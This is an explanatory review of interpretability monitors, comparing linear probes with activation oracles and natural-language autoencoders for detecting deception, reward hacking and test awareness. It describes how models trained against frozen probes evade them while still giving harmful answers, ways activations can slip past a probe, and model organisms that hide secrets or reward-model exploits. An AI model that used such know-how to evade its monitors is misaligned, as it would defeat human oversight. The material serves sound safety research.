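# Whether Learned Activation Decoders Are Harder to Evade Than Linear Probes

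## What does it mean to evade a probe or a decoder?

A language model turns text into numbers, performs many steps of arithmetic on them and turns the result back into text. Anyone who runs the model can inspect the numbers in between, and researchers have built several kinds of tool to search them for things the text may not show, such as deception, cheating on a task or awareness of being tested. The simplest is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a cut-off. One of the newest is a second language model that describes the numbers in words. The second model might be harder to evade because it is larger and more flexible, but testing this requires a clear definition of "evade" and a fair way to compare such different tools.

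The question has become more pressing because reading what a model writes, the easier way to monitor it, may be getting less reliable. Many models write out their working before they answer, and a monitor can read this chain of thought. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had become more concerned that this kind of monitoring will degrade, because more of a model's reasoning may not appear in its text. Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey considers methods that inspect a model's internals more urgent as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful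 monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

The evidence that internal methods work is mixed, however urgent the need for them. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, lists several tasks on which probes match or outperform text-reading monitors, but it also cites a study in which access to a model's internals did not measurably help an automated auditing agent.

### Activations and the detectors that read them

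Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between a model's input words and its output words. A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds its output to the list. An activation is this list at one layer and one token, written as a vector *h*. A 200-token text therefore yields 200 activations at every layer, each with thousands of entries in a large model. The target model is the model whose activations someone is reading, and a detector is any method that uses activations to judge whether some property is present.

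Individual entries of *h* seldom stand for individual concepts. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy case: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", 2 and 3 "bread". If concepts are combinations of entries, then a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a **linear probe** measures how far an activation points that way:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation *h* by the matching weight in *w*, adds the products and a constant *b* to get a score, and flags the property as present if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the weights for "cat" are (0.8, 0, 0.35), *b* is zero and the threshold is 0.5. An activation of (1, 0, 0.4) scores 0.94 and is flagged, while (0, 1, 0) scores zero and is not. The boundary between flagged and unflagged activations is a flat surface, a hyperplane perpendicular to *w*.

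The weights come from labelled examples. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing the intended task) by subtracting one average activation from another on simple synthetic code examples. For *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that run errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, Zhang, Yan and colleagues instead fitted the weights by logistic regression. Their probes score every token the agent wrote and use the highest score for the whole run.

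A **nonlinear probe** is still a small classifier, but its boundary can bend. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes linear and nonlinear probes in one formula, *w*·φ(*h*) + *b*. In the linear probe, φ(*h*) is *h*. In the nonlinear probe, φ(*h*) = ReLU(*Eh* + *e*), where a matrix *E* and a vector *e* transform the activation and ReLU sets negative results to zero, which creates the bends in the boundary. The same study also combines 16 probes and flags an activation if any one of them fires, so an activation must get past all 16 to evade detection. Other designs vary what the probe reads. Attention probes learn which tokens to weigh most heavily, and the probe in *Telling FIBS* attends over activations from all layers and tokens.

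**Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) monitors** represent an activation as a mixture of a few features from a learned dictionary, then base their verdict on those features. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) groups them with linear probes as ways of extracting safety-relevant features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAE monitors a valuable tool, but Astral Codex Ten, which is commentary rather than research, says that many features proved vaguer than their labels and that lie detectors built on such dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods.

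A **language decoder** is a language model trained to turn activations into text. One main kind, the activation oracle, takes activations and a question and answers in words (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). The other, the natural-language autoencoder, pairs a model that describes an activation with a model that rebuilds the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Neither produces a verdict without a further step, such as a yes-or-no question or a reader who judges the description, and that step can introduce its own mistakes.

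### What counts as evasion

A target model evades a detector when it shows a property but the detector indicates that the property is absent. For example, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned models to lower the score of a fixed probe for harmfulness. The models' activations soon moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers. This would not have been evasion if the harmful answers had also stopped, because the low score would then have been correct.

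Taken literally, though, the definition counts every missed case as evasion, and many misses are weak evidence of how easily a detector can be evaded. A more useful definition counts a miss as evasion only if the detector could recognise the property in comparable cases and something then changed the activations so that it no longer did. Researchers have to rule out three other explanations before they can call a miss evasion in this sense.

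A detector can miss something through ordinary error, without any pressure to evade it. Language decoders can do this by answering too vaguely. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes safety tests of publicly released oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle that gives a generic answer about a deceptive activation has missed the deception, but it might have given the same answer without any evasion. Evasion therefore shows up as a rise in the miss rate over a baseline, and a study that reports no baseline cannot demonstrate it.

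A second possibility is that the model does not represent the property. Nothing can be read from an activation that is not in it. The labels in *AgentDecept* show how easily this slips in. An automated auditor compares what an agent told the user with the record of what it did and saw. To count as concealment, an omission must concern a fact the agent already knew. Falsification requires only an explicit claim that the record contradicts. On that wording an agent could falsify a result that it mistakenly treats as true, and a probe for deception that stayed quiet would have overlooked nothing inside the model. (The opposite case exists as well: *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words.)

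A detector can also fail on data unlike its training data. Nobody fitting a probe for "cat" can cover every context, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and a model may have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as metaphor. A probe fitted on the first may miss the third without any change in the model. Zhang and colleagues' set-up has a similar gap. They replayed transcripts from other models through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and probed GLM's activations. A miss there reflects how GLM represents another model's deception, so it can't establish whether the deceiving agent's own activations would evade a probe.

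Evasion can come from chosen inputs or from training, and a detector may withstand one but not the other. With chosen inputs, a person, or the model through its own earlier output, supplies text that shifts the activations for that one conversation without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights. If training rewards a model for results that depend on a concept but penalises it whenever a probe detects the concept, the model can satisfy both by storing the concept somewhere the probe does not measure. Astral Codex Ten rightly puts "try" in quotation marks when describing this, because the model does not need to intend it. Training favours the weights that hide the concept if they earn more reward than the weights that do not.

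Drift occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose and its internal representations shift, so that a detector fitted to the old version starts missing cases. To someone monitoring the detector, this looks the same as evasion, even though nothing in the training targeted the detector. A detector that fails under accidental change is unlikely to withstand training aimed at defeating it.

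### Recall, false alarms and fair comparison

Recall is the share of bad cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both, and a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked bad case scores above a randomly picked innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

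A poor detector can have a high AUROC. If 2% of the innocent cases score above every bad case, and every bad case scores above the other 98%, the AUROC is 0.98. But with the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags only innocent cases, so its recall is zero. The AUROC is still high because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that produce too many false positives to be usable.

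When bad responses are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines how many responses a reviewer must read. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are bad and a detector flags all 10. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also raises about 100 false alarms, so the reviewer reads about 11 responses for each bad one. At 25%, it raises about 2,500 false alarms, and the reviewer reads about 250 responses for each bad one. If recall at the 1% rate were only 20%, the reviewer would read about 102 responses and find two of the 10 bad ones.

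False positives are less of a problem where bad behaviour is common. Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks. If half of 10,000 runs contain reward hacking, a 1% false-positive rate produces 50 false alarms alongside up to 5,000 real cases. But the behaviour that most worries safety researchers is rare, and the number of transcripts to check can be large. A recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire. If nearly all of them were benign, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 4.8 million false alarms.

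Detectors therefore have to be compared at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a linear probe has a false-positive rate of 1%, an activation oracle has one of 25%, and the model has learned to lower both detectors' scores. The oracle will probably still flag more of the bad cases, but the probe might too if its threshold were lowered until it also flagged 25% of innocent cases. A fair comparison sets the thresholds so that both detectors flag the same share of innocent cases, then measures recall before and after the model learns to lower the scores. The innocent cases should come from the changed model, because its activations on them may also have shifted, and a threshold that used to give a 1% false-positive rate may no longer do so.

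Published results do not always give detection rates at a known false-positive rate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its nonlinear probe's false-positive rate at 5% on validation data, but trains the probe on data from outside the environments where it is used, so the rate in use could differ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but leaves the entry blank for test sets with fewer than 100 innocent cases, where a single false positive exceeds 1%. Language decoders pose a more basic problem because they produce sentences, not scores to which a threshold can be applied. One remedy is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes work that discards answers below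 a set level of agreement, and the share of sampled answers that report the property could also serve as a score.

### Frozen and refitted detectors

A frozen detector is not trained further after its initial training, while a refitted one is retrained as the target model changes. This difference can decide the outcome of a test. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models quickly evaded the frozen probes. When the researchers instead trained the probes for a few more steps after every update to the model, harmful answers fell substantially, and linear and nonlinear probes behaved similarly.

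Refitting a probe takes little compute. For each refit, that study ran the same labelled set of 750 harmful and 750 benign completions through the current model and adjusted the probe's weights to the new activations. Refitting does require labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which may be scarce for the behaviours that matter most.

Refitting a language decoder takes more work than refitting a linear probe. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports using about a million training examples, with 10 hours of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. That is modest for a single training run but impractical to repeat after every update to a target model. The paper trains its oracles on a base model's activations and applies them to fine-tuned variants without further training, so in practice they are frozen detectors. If a refitted linear probe keeps working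 after such an oracle fails, the cause may be the refitting rather than the type of detector.

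## How do language decoders turn activations into answers?

A linear probe needs one weight for each entry of an activation. A language decoder is a whole language model, which initially accepts tokens but not vectors from the middle of another model. Training must teach it to treat such a vector as part of a prompt and to write something true about it.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train models to answer questions about images. It is hard to find activations for which the right answer is already known, so they gave the target model an instruction and then asked about the instruction's effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reprint an example in which the user asks for a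 logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The decoder receives activations from that conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and learns to reply that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

Some earlier methods did not train the decoder. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast LatentQA with Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a language model without further training. Training seems to matter a good deal. *Activation Oracles* compared trained decoders with untrained copies on seven classification tasks, and the untrained copies scored close to chance, though prompt wording may partly explain this.

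### Inside an activation oracle

The oracle in *Activation Oracles* is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the model's layers while the original weights stay fixed. Using the oracle takes two runs.

In the first run, the target model processes some text, and the user saves its activations at one layer, **v**₁ to **v***K*. The user then writes the oracle a prompt that contains the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark in the paper) for each saved activation, and a question. If the text is a film review and the user saves three activations from layer 18, the prompt would contain "Layer 18", three placeholders, and a question about whether the review is positive.

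In the second run, the oracle processes this prompt. After its second layer, the software changes the oracle's own activation **h***ᵢ* at each placeholder:

**h**′*ᵢ* = **h***ᵢ* + ‖**h***ᵢ*‖ · **v***ᵢ* / ‖**v***ᵢ*‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing **v***ᵢ* by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖**h***ᵢ*‖ gives it the same length as the activation already there. If **h***ᵢ* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a saved activation of (0, 20) becomes (0, 5), and adding the two gives (3, 9). The later layers process this vector like any other. The question's tokens draw on it through attention, and the oracle writes its answer one token at a time.

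Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation outright. When the oracle researchers tried that after the second layer, the activations arriving at the placeholder grew 100,000-fold during training, and adding vectors of matched length fixed the problem. (Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 still uses replacement, at the first layer.)

The roughly one million training examples come in three types. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from web text or chat logs and has to produce the tokens just before or after them, which requires no human labels. Another 336,000 turn seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions about, for example, sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Two thirds of the classification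 examples supply a single activation, because an oracle with activations for the whole sentence could rebuild the sentence and classify that instead.

The variety of training tasks helped. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mix that included the text-prediction task beat one without it on most measures, even though predicting web text has no obvious connection to uncovering secrets. Training on the full million examples worked better still.

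The researchers trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, they took activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, and used the 50% layer for most tests. Classification also worked at 33% and 66%, depths not used in training, but it was much worse in the first tenth of the model. The secret-keeping tests were more sensitive to depth, with lower scores at 75% than at 50%.

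### What the first oracles recovered

For their main tests, the researchers used models that others had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT each play Taboo, giving hints about one secret word without stating it. The researchers told the target model to reveal its word, and it did not. They then passed its activations to the oracle and asked what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the other interpretability methods.

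Each model in a second group had learned to assume that the user was a particular gender, male or female, and to deny knowing it. The oracle named the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The third kind of secret was an instruction encoded in the prompt, which the target model followed without revealing it. Here the margin was small, 59% against 52%. On two of the three tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that needs no access to activations, which is to make the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is..."

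The Taboo score depends heavily on which activations the user supplies. The oracle scored 21% when given every activation in the prompt, and noticeably higher when given only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. For an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions, this change raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%. Someone auditing a real model would not know the secret, so they could not choose the activations by checking which ones gave the right answer.

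All these target models had learned to keep a secret out of their output, but their training didn't penalise them for activations that an oracle could interpret. The successes therefore show that information missing from the text was still available in the activations. The 79% of Taboo answers that were wrong reflect ordinary error, not evasion, and a later study could use that error rate as a baseline for measuring evasion.

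The test on hidden goals used six models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, so the models behaved normally on most other subjects. The researchers asked the original and fine-tuned models for something unrelated, a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and computed the difference between their activations over the first ten tokens. The oracle described this difference. An auditing agent built on GPT-5 read ten such descriptions, questioned both models and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about.

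A grading model scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The oracle averaged about 2, the same as an existing method that needs separate tuning for each task. A 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. The low average is less disappointing given that only one of the six models showed any broader misalignment for the agent to notice. This use of the oracle requires subtracting the original model's activations, but a monitor watching a single model in use would have only that model's raw activations.

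In a third test, the target models were fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle had to name a fact, such as a person's favourite food, from activations on a sentence containing only the person's name. The open-model oracles answered about 14% correctly, up from about 5% without training, and the Claude oracle answered 35% correctly. The target models answered over 80% of such questions correctly, but only about 55% when the same facts were tested with yes-or-no questions. The researchers suspect that the activations may not hold the facts very robustly, in which case some of the facts the oracle missed were not in the activations.

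### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle learns mostly from examples where somebody knows what the activation contains, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see as a central limit on such methods. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) instead judges a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, a test that works on any activation without a known answer. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that Slava Chalnev independently invented the same design.

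The first of the two models, the activation verbalizer, has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt is fixed and asks for a description of a vector, and the activation, scaled to a set length, takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The second model, the activation reconstructor, contains only the target's layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It processes the description, and a final learned transformation turns its last activation into a guess at the original. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

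*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description, AR(*z*) is the reconstruction, and E is an average over many activations and descriptions. The paper reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, because a small change in its weights makes a small change in its guess. The verbalizer cannot learn this way, because its weights affect the error only through the words it produces. Words are discrete, so there is no slightly adjusted version of "rabbit" that would reduce the error a little, and gradients cannot pass back through the text to the verbalizer's weights.

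Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring finished descriptions. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward of −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², so a smaller error means a higher reward. Computing this reward doesn't require knowing what the activation encodes. Training then makes the better descriptions in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. If "a nursery rhyme about a rabbit" leads to an error of 0.2 and "a recipe for stew" to 0.6, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first.

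This loss doesn't require the verbalizer's text to be in English or even to make sense. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text behind each activation, which brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept the verbalizer close to its earlier way of writing. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

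The description still omits 20 to 40% of the variance. The loss weights all variance equally, whether or not it matters for safety. If the direction that marks deception carried 0.5% of the variance, never mentioning deception would lower a verbalizer's score by at most 0.005.

Editing the descriptions gives some evidence that they capture information the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the verses were garbled.

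NLAs take a lot of compute to train. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, on top of the initial fine-tuning. Training the oracle for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 12 GPU-hours. Running an NLA is also slow because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so a 200-token text would produce about 100,000 tokens of description for one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

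### NLAs in safety audits

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for unspoken test awareness, where the model represents a situation as a test but never writes that it is one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses, generated an NLA description for each, and had a grading model decide whether the description referred to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

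On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's written output contained no sign of awareness.

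There are no ground-truth labels for what the model represented, so these figures don't measure recall in the usual sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and the measure fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. When they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they pushed away from that direction. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks test awareness, but it can't show how much awareness the NLA missed.

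The NLA certainly missed some cases of awareness. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it found awareness less often than the model wrote about it. The researchers attribute this to sampling 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If 20 of 5,000 tokens carried the signal, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

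The target in the auditing benchmark was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research documents about 52 biases that reward models (the models that score answers during training) supposedly share. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target, used whatever tools it had and wrote a report. The audit counted as successful only if the report established that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it showed behaviors such as adding chocolate.

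Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

Two details limit how far this result generalizes. First, the researchers built the NLA from a copy of the misaligned target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents even though the NLA's training did not include them. Second, NLAs trained on activations from a layer just before the target's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. When the agent could search the documents on which the target was first trained, search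 alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### From text to a score

The neatest way to turn a decoder's words into a score is to ask a yes-or-no question and ignore the answer that the decoder actually writes. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Subtracting the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" gives a gap *d*, and the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two is:

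P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*)

Suppose *d* is −2 for a deceptive activation and −5 for an innocent one. The shares are about 12% and 0.7%, so the oracle's written answer is "No" both times, even though a threshold of *d* = −3 separates the two cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found a similar problem in practice with oracles built on Qwen models, which often default to "No" whatever the question. This pushes their accuracy down to near chance while the gap still carries a strong signal. AUROC captures that signal and also varies less with the wording of the question.

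*Telling FIBS* directly compared an oracle with a probe on models that deny having a hidden goal. It used the same kind of score, with "No" as the answer that indicated a lie. The oracle had the higher AUROC on three of the eight test models, the probe had the higher AUROC on one, and they tied on the other four. The paper cautions that the comparison is not like for like.

Researchers can also use answers other than "yes" and "no". In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they ask an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and measure the gap between the oracle's scores for those two words. Oracles can favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers ask in both orders and average the results. If the true gap is *s* and the last option gets a bonus of *c*, the two readings are *s* − *c* and *s* + *c*, and their average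 is *s*.

A related approach measures how strongly an activation points to a particular word. The logit lens, an older tool, feeds an activation directly into the model's output layer to get a probability for every token. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores the lens's output by summing the probabilities of relevant tokens among the 100 most likely. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* applies the same operation inside an oracle and records how high the target word ranks. These scores are precise, but they require knowing which word to look for, so they suit experiments with planted secrets better than monitoring for unknown ones.

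When a decoder answers in free text, a person or model has to judge the answer. *How to train your model organism* uses a language model to rate how relevant an oracle's description is to the target's planted quirk, then keeps the highest rating across two layers. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, an investigating agent receives five separately sampled oracle answers for every token position and reaches its own conclusion. Taking the highest of many ratings, or counting any hit among many answers, makes a false alarm more likely.

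Under the NLA study's rule, one flagged description out of 50 is enough to mark a transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, about 39% of unaware transcripts would be marked by mistake. To keep that share to 1%, the grader could wrongly flag only about 1 description in 5,000. The rule did well in the study, marking only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions as aware, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. But 50 sessions are too few to confirm that it wrongly marks only 1% of unaware transcripts.

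*Building Better Activation Oracles* also used agreement between repeated answers as a filter, on a secret-word task where an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. Accuracy on those items was 94.3%, but they made up only 19.4% of the total. Out of 100 secrets, the oracle would give about 18 correct answers with the filter and about 47 without it.

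### One activation, three readings

The toy "cat" probe from earlier can only score an activation. It gives (1, 0, 0.4) a score of 0.94, which is above its threshold of 0.5. Determining whether the text is about a pet or a metaphor would require another probe, trained on another set of labelled examples.

For an oracle, the software first rescales the activation to the length of the vector at the placeholder. If that length is 2, the activation becomes roughly (1.86, 0, 0.74) before the software adds it to that vector. The user can ask whether the text is about a cat and compute the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", then ask a different question about the same activation without new training.

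For an NLA, the software scales the activation down to length 1, giving about (0.93, 0, 0.37), then multiplies it by a constant and inserts it into the prompt. The verbalizer might write that the text concerns a household pet, probably a cat. Nobody has to ask about cats specifically, but a judge still has to decide whether "probably a cat" counts. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the squared error is about 0.012. This error measures the description as a whole, so it can't confirm the word "cat".

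Halving the activation to (0.5, 0, 0.2) lowers the probe's score to 0.47, below its threshold, but doesn't change the input to the oracle or the NLA, because both discard length when they rescale. Training that shrank an activation without changing its direction would therefore evade this probe and leave both decoders unaffected. A probe fitted to activations of length 1 would have the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't come from using language. If a model stored information only in an activation's length, neither the decoders nor the rescaled probe could recover it from that activation.

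## How accurate are language decoders when nothing is hidden from them?

A model has little need to evade a detector that often misses a property even when the model isn't hiding it. If an oracle catches 20% of deceptive answers from a model that has never trained against a detector, evasion can lower that rate by at most 20 percentage points. Such an oracle can look robust because its AUROC stays at 0.55 after the target model trains against it, but a score that barely beats chance had little room to fall.

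None of the target models in this section learned to hide anything from a detector that reads activations, though some kept secrets out of their text.

### Vague answers and invented details

The first oracles did well on secret-keeping models and much worse on other safety tasks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that in tests of released Qwen3 oracles, many answers were generic and others were specific but wrong. When researchers asked for the result of an arithmetic problem before the target model had written it, the oracle kept naming 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives a similar example of an oracle confusing ice cubes with hen houses.

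Vague answers cause a monitor to miss cases, and invented details can cause false alarms. The wording doesn't reveal either problem, because oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. One of three fixable causes identified in the Qwen3 tests was the lack of calibration training, which would teach an oracle to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

The training questions may also be to blame. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that many of the LatentQA questions about system prompts ask for details that are hard to recover from the activations. An oracle that has to answer them anyway learns to guess or give vague answers. The questions are also about the contents of a user's prompt, while an auditor usually wants to know about the model's own reasoning.

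NLAs also invent details, although their training doesn't involve answering questions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as NLA training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the target model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how reliable such details are. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent alternatives containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A description can therefore be about the right conversation but unreliable on the specific claim an auditor cares about.

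Penalising a decoder's false claims during training can make its descriptions vaguer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training. False claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions hedged more. For one event notice, the baseline description wrongly named several universities, while the version trained with this reward mentioned a "likely university setting". Applying the same reward only for a short phase at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate with a much smaller increase in vagueness.

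### What better training changed

*Building Better Activation Oracles* replaces the LatentQA questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet took chains of thought that the target model had written, split each one in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. An oracle trained this way practises answering questions about what the target model is about to think, and can't rely as much on what the model has already written.

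The same researchers built AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles. Some tests have an exact answer, such as a secret word or the option the target model would pick on a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning. In others, a language model judges whether the oracle's description is specific and supported. The benchmark adjusts its scores for chance, so guessing earns about zero.

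An oracle trained with the original recipe scored 0.244. Changing only the question set raised the score to 0.310, the largest single gain and about a third of the eventual total gain. Replacing only the web pages in the prediction task with the target model's own chains of thought raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. These two gains may overlap, because the new questions also come from the model's chains of thought.

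Changing the layer also helped. The oracle scored highest at layer 22, 62% of the way through the target model, where it did 0.025 better than at layer 18, the midpoint. Supplying five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, raised the score further, most of all on tasks that compare two versions of a model. The last change doubled the strength with which the software adds the target's activation to the oracle's own. With all the changes combined, the oracle scored 0.435.

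The researchers describe marginal gains in capability and substantial gains in ease of use. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative improvement, but many answers were still generic. Hallucination got worse at first, probably because the new questions encouraged more specific claims, which are easier to prove wrong. After that first step, the score for avoiding hallucination rose steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%. The language models that graded the open-ended answers were noisy, but the ranking of the recipes stayed the same across repeated runs.

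On one task, the oracle did much better when it received activations from more tokens. Reasoning models sometimes backtrack, abandoning one line of argument and starting another, and the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to do so. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the final token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. Hallucinations also fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. The reasons for backtracking seem to be spread over many tokens, so a study that supplies only one activation may underestimate an oracle's accuracy.

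For comparison, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B the same question and gave it the full text instead of activations. The oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match that answer and did better with 50. So the activations helped, but an average score of 2.10 out of 5 is still poor.

### Scores, thresholds and confidence

Some of the early failures came from the way researchers scored the answers. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level, but an AUROC of 0.83. The two scores differed because the Qwen oracles answered "No" by default.

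An AUROC of 0.83 shows that the oracle detected a real signal, but it may not be enough for a monitor. Suppose the scores of the sycophantic and innocent cases follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.83 then puts the curves' centres about 1.35 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of innocent cases lies 2.33 standard deviations above the innocent centre, or about 0.98 above the sycophantic one, so it catches only about 16% of sycophantic cases. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the example shows that an oracle can score well above chance and still miss most sycophantic cases.

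*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* examined whether an oracle's confidence can separate its good answers from its bad ones. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The study tested four oracles, for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on Taboo models with 20 possible secret words. It ran each oracle on 6,000 combinations of secret word, prompt and question, and compared five ways of measuring the oracle's confidence.

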